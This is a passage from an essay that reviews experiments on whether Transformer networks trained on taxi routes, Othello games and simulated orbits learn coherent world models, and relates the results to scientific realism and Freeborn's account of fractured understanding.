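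Legal next moves can be weak evidence that the networks had learned the street map. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because a move is illegal only when the column is full. Two positions that differ greatly may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so testing one move at a time rarely reveals the difference.

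They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network with a map should allow the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different places, it should allow some continuations after one that it rules out after the other. The researchers counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1 percent. A perfect map would score 1 on every measure:

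| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same place treated alike | Different places told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

*The last column gives the share of distinguishing continuations that the network got right.*

The network trained on random walks told different places apart almost perfectly. But about half the time, it allowed different continuations from the same place depending on the route the car had taken, even though the route doesn't change which streets lie ahead.

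The test may underrate the other two networks. A network trained only on shortest routes can reasonably give a legal but roundabout turn a probability below 1 percent, and the test then counts that turn as one the network rules out. This objection doesn't apply to the network trained on random walks, because its training data included many roundabout turns.

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by that network's directions from 6,400 of its routes, adding imaginary streets only where real ones could not account for a route. The resulting map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. To test whether occasional random mistakes by a network with a good map could explain this, they introduced random errors into correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's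 errors are not just random. However, the reconstructed map makes the network look worse than it is, because nearly all its routes were legal and most of the streets it used were real.

Detours are a more practical test. At each turn, with some probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn and let it continue. The share of routes that were still legal throughout was:

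| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trained on random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of such routes would include a detour, and about a third failed. So a single detour was apparently enough to make most of the affected routes fail, whereas a driver with a map would find another way.

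The two networks predicted the next turn about equally well, but performed very differently when detours were added. The network trained on random walks still performed well with detours at half of all turns, so an imperfect map can be very useful.

The same thing happened with Othello. When the researchers replaced some of the moves, the network trained on random games still played almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Random data may be more informative because shortest routes and expert games cover only a small part of what is possible. But the amount of data also differed in both comparisons. For example, there were 91 million random walks and only 2.9 million shortest routes. Another network was trained on 31 million routes with altered distances and was as large as the one trained on random walks. It did no better than the network trained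 on shortest routes, so more data of the same kind does not seem to be enough.

### What a network assumes about new tasks

A network might encode more information about its domain than its original task requires. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues therefore examined how networks learn new tasks, with a method called an inductive bias probe. Many rules fit any small set of examples, and a network's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of these rules rather than others. If a network has a world model, it should tend to learn rules that depend only on the state of the world.

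To find out, they give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled inputs. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and compare the copies' outputs on other inputs. As before, "respect" measures whether a network treats inputs with the same state alike, and "distinguish" measures whether it treats inputs with different states differently. In the published scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

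An inductive bias probe depends only on whether two states are the same, so it doesn't matter how the network encodes them. This is an advantage over linear probes, which failed on Othello-GPT until researchers replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours".

One test used a line of five positions, on which a walker moves left, moves right or stays in place. A Transformer trained on such walks always predicted a legal move, but it scored only 0.48 for respect and 0.68 for distinguish. An LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The Transformer's legal predictions are not very impressive here, since the only illegal moves are those past the ends of the line.

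In Othello, the Transformer scored 0.70 for respect and 0.62 for distinguish. A Transformer with no training on Othello moves scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had made the network worse at telling boards apart. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the trained network was merging boards that allow the same next moves. Its distinguish score was 0.46 for such boards and 0.63 for boards that allow different next moves. All five kinds of network tested showed the same tendency. When they fine-tuned one network to output the whole board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

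Merging these boards makes sense for a network trained to predict one move at a time. But two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones later. Such boards belong to different causal states, and a perfect predictor has to distinguish them. The edits to Othello-GPT also showed that such a network can use a detailed representation of the board. The networks may therefore retain the differences between boards but tend not to use them when learning a new task from a few examples.

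In the same study, the researchers also trained networks to judge properties of the board that have little to do with legal moves, such as which colour has more discs. A Transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one that started from scratch. It was also better at judging how black's discs were divided between the top and bottom halves of the board, at 96.5 percent compared with 85.5. The network had evidently learned something reusable about the board from predicting moves, even though its score for distinguishing boards had fallen.

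### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler discovered in the early seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, with the Sun at one focus. His laws made accurate predictions but did not explain why the orbits had this shape. Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also covers falling objects and tides:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would discover Newton's law.

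They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On systems outside the training data, its R² was above 0.9999. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. If it already represented the masses and distances in Newton's law, this should have been easy, but its predictions were poor. To find out what law these predictions implied, the researchers used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They applied it to five samples of the predictions and got five formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. In another, it was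 proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When they applied symbolic regression to the predictions of a very simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But each of the five samples consisted of 1,000 random points from the same test data. If the network's predictions follow no simple formula, the search for one will probably find a different bad approximation each time. The experiment shows that the network did not learn Newton's law of force, but it does not show that the network learned five other laws instead.

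There is also little reason to expect this network to represent force, which depends on the planet's mass. That mass has almost no effect on the orbit, because the simulated stars were at least 500 times heavier than their planets and the planets did not attract one another. Even a perfect predictor of these orbits would not need to represent the planets' masses. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which in principle is enough to work out the effect of the masses. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. Symbolic regression again produced a wrong law, with the force proportional to m₁/eʳ, so the missing masses cannot fully explain the failure.

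### Ellipses instead of forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn et al., 2026) traces part of the problem to tokenization. The orbit network's designers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token, whose vector started out random. Because the network did not receive coordinates as numbers, it had to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, much as a language model has to learn that March comes before April.

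It learned this only partly. Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in the published network's token vectors that would put the bins in the right order, and the best one had an R² of about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using these vectors, it broke up into four blurry clumps. In a simpler experiment with waves in one dimension, they found that the quality of such a map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

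1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues argue that a network with a poor map cannot calculate distances reliably, let alone forces. This seems too strong, because the same network predicted positions extremely accurately, so its later layers must have compensated for much of the map's inaccuracy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store positions in a way that a linear probe would miss.

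Repairing the map did not produce Newton's law either. They trained new Transformers on the coordinates themselves, using simulated orbits of one planet around a fixed sun. Networks of this kind tend to go astray when they build on their own predictions, since small errors add up. The researchers therefore added random errors to the positions during training, which taught the networks to recover. Then they varied how many past positions a network could use, and probed for the force and for properties of the ellipse, such as its length, width and direction:

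| Past positions available | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

A network with only two positions has little choice but to compute something like the force. It can extend the straight line between them, but then it has to correct for gravity:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

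The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass, and in these simulations it depends only on where the planet is. Instead of using the acceleration, a network given 100 positions can compute the ellipse from them and continue along it. This also averages out errors in the individual positions, so it predicted more accurately than the network given two. If we picked the network that predicts better, we would therefore pick the one that represents the force less precisely.

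The network's predictive success was a good sign that it represented something, but it represented the elliptical orbit rather than the gravitational force. Liu and colleagues call this network a mere curve-fitter that has effectively memorized its training distribution. That description understates what the network learned, because the simulated planets do move in ellipses, and the network describes a whole orbit with a few numbers instead of storing a list of positions.

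The evidence for both kinds of network comes only from linear probes, as the researchers acknowledge. They did not change the encoded ellipse to see whether the predicted path changed with it. Without a baseline, it is hard to tell whether an R² of 0.9 for the force means that the network partly represents it, or only that the force is easy to estimate from the planet's position. The researchers also did not look for ellipses in the original orbit network. That network could use a long record of past positions, so it may well have fitted ellipses too, though this is conjecture.

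### Underdetermination and the pessimistic induction

For a single planet and a fixed sun, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law predict exactly the same positions, so no record of successful predictions, however long, can show which of them a network uses. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The evidence fits more than one theory, so we cannot use it to decide which to believe.

Sometimes new evidence solves the problem. If a passing star pulled the planet off course, Newton's law would predict its new path, but the old ellipse would not. The evidence has to come from cases where the two theories make different predictions, as it did when the taxi networks were tested on detours, so observing more undisturbed orbits would not help.

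Underdetermination limits what the no-miracles argument can establish. A network that predicts orbits this accurately has probably captured something about them, since its success would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. But representing either ellipses or forces would explain that success, so the argument gives us no reason to prefer forces. Physicists prefer Newton's law because it also explains tides, falling apples and much else, though those explanations don't help a network that only ever predicts orbits.

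Larry Laudan argued against realism that successful past theories have turned out to be wrong, so today's may well be wrong too. This argument is now usually called the pessimistic induction. For example, physicists once explained heat as a fluid called caloric and light as waves in an invisible substance called the ether, but neither substance exists.

A similar argument about networks would be weak as a statistical inference. The argument would be that the taxi networks, the orbit network and the Othello network trained on championship games all predicted well but lacked the world model that researchers expected, so the next successful network will probably lack it too. These examples are few and not a random sample, and the Othello network trained on random games is a clear exception. Whether a network counts as a failure also depends on what the researchers expected. Someone who had predicted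 that a network given 100 past positions would find ellipses would count it as a success.

Realists have answered Laudan by being more selective about what they believe. In 1989, John Worrall pointed out that Augustin Fresnel's equations for the reflection of light survived the ether theory from which Fresnel had derived them. They reappeared in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and are still in use. Worrall concluded that we should accept the structure of the world that a successful theory's equations describe, but not the theory's account of the world's underlying nature. This view is called structural realism. Others, such as Stathis Psillos, would believe the parts of a theory that were needed for its success. For example, Pierre-Simon Laplace believed that heat was a fluid, caloric, when he calculated the speed of sound, but his calculation did not depend on this assumption.

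Applied to networks, the selective version of the no-miracles argument justifies belief only in the representations that produce a network's success. The orbit network's success is evidence that it represents the shape and timing of orbits, because these are enough to predict positions, but not that it represents masses or forces. The taxi networks' legal turns are evidence that the networks represent which streets leave an intersection, at least on familiar kinds of route, but not that they recognize an intersection regardless of how the car reached it. These conclusions are weaker than the claims that a network has a map or has learned physics, but the experiments described here do not refute them.

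The usual objection to selective realism is that we can identify the parts of a theory that matter only in hindsight. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves needed an ether to carry them, so they would have counted the ether among the essential parts of their theory. This is less of a problem for networks, because researchers can intervene to test which parts matter without waiting for a better theory. They could change the activations that encode the length of the ellipse and check whether the network then predicts a larger orbit. If it does, the encoded ellipse helps produce the network's accurate predictions.

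### Fractured understanding

David Freeborn proposes a general account of such partial models in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. On his account, a system understands a property of a thing if it contains a model that tracks the property without merely memorizing it, stable rules connect the model to the thing, and the system uses the model to derive its predictions. Understanding comes in degrees. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could predict Mars's position from his tables of observations, so he understood a little about its motion, but Kepler understood more, and Newton more still.

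According to Freeborn's "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis", deep networks often understand things in this sense but fall short of the scientific ideal. They usually don't derive what they know from anything more fundamental, their internal variables are not the natural ones for the subject, and their knowledge consists of locally reliable pieces rather than a few general principles. Freeborn borrows the term "monstrous" from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who uses it for a theory in which evidence for one part doesn't support the others. Newton's theory is the opposite, since observing a cannonball can support its claims about the Moon.

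Part of Freeborn's explanation is that large networks are flexible enough to fit their data piece by piece. Training rewards low error whether or not the solution is unified, and a patchwork is often easier to find.

If the hypothesis is right, we can infer little from a model's success in one region of a domain about how it will do in another. This fits the taxi network trained on shortest routes very well, since it was nearly perfect until the first detour. It also fits the finding of Nikankin and colleagues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than by memorization or the general rule. Such models handle small numbers well and make more mistakes as the numbers get larger.

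The hypothesis fits the ellipse-fitting networks less well. A network that encodes an ellipse's length, width and direction has one compact model of the whole orbit rather than a patchwork. It does badly on a test for forces because its model is not the one being tested for. A fractured model would fail too, so failure alone does not show that a network's understanding is fractured.

Freeborn ran a similar experiment with Brahe's observations of Mars. A network that learned the planet's position in the sky directly as a function of time could fill in the gaps between observations, but it had no model of the orbit. When Freeborn built Kepler's ellipse into the system and let it learn only the details, it estimated the orbit's eccentricity, a measure of how elongated it is, at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn left open whether a more powerful network could manage with less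 built in. The networks that Liu and colleagues trained suggest that it could, since they had no ellipse built in. But their task was easier, because they learned from thousands of simulated orbits seen from a fixed sun instead of a few observations from a moving Earth.

Another of Freeborn's examples shows that a patchwork can be temporary. A small Transformer learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It trained on 60 percent of all possible pairs and soon got those right, but it did badly on the rest for a long time. Then its accuracy on the unseen pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100 percent. Its internal scores had become organized around the sum of the two numbers, the only thing the answer depends on. The network had apparently replaced memorized answers with a general rule.

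Freeborn accepts exceptions like this because the hypothesis is only about what networks typically do. But allowing exceptions makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a network that succeeds can be credited with understanding, and any later failure can be attributed to that understanding being fractured. The hypothesis would be more informative if it predicted where a network would fail. The taxi and Othello results suggest one such prediction, that networks develop more fragmented models when their training data include only a few of the ways to reach each state. Researchers could test this by varying how many of those ways the data include while keeping the amount of data and the size of the network fixed.

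The complaint about unnatural variables is less convincing. Othello-GPT's categories "mine" and "yours" suit the task better than "black" and "white", as Freeborn recognizes. A network whose categories differ from ours may be harder to interpret but understand its subject just as well.

### From small networks to large language models

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025), a guide for economists, cites the taxi and orbit studies. It concludes that the evidence on whether language models have world models is mixed at best, so researchers should not assume that a model's mistakes are just noise around an accurate picture of the world. Mullainathan and Rambachan co-wrote both studies, so this assessment is not independent. The guide advises researchers to check a model's output against a small sample that people have labelled, which is sensible whether or not language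 models resemble the taxi networks.

These results may not extend to language models. The taxi networks were trained only on routes, whereas a language model's training text describes the same streets in guidebooks, novels, news reports and complaints about traffic, and a single map would help to predict all of them. The text also states Newton's law, so a language model does not have to infer it from orbits.

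But text is also a much less reliable record of streets and planets than the routes and simulated orbits were. If a network can fail to learn a coherent map from millions of error-free routes, more training text will not necessarily give a language model one. Freeborn sets language models aside for a related reason. Whether they understand language is a different question from whether this gives them an understanding of the world, and the two questions need different evidence.

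The small networks therefore show that a Transformer can predict the next step almost perfectly without the world model that people would naturally attribute to it, and they show which tests can reveal this. They can't establish how often this happens in large language models.

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight large language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. When the clues determined the whole arrangement, GPT-4 solved every puzzle. The researchers then checked whether each model allowed the same further statements after sets of clues that were worded differently but left the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 scored only 0.21 out of 1, and the best model, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53. So a model could solve the puzzles without consistently treating equivalent clues as equivalent. The test is strict, however, because a model that understands the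 clues but makes an occasional mistake would also lose points.

In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading models of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict it at the others. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting the sun but did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from any model's answers. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better. But all three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so they lacked the ability to recognize that it applied.
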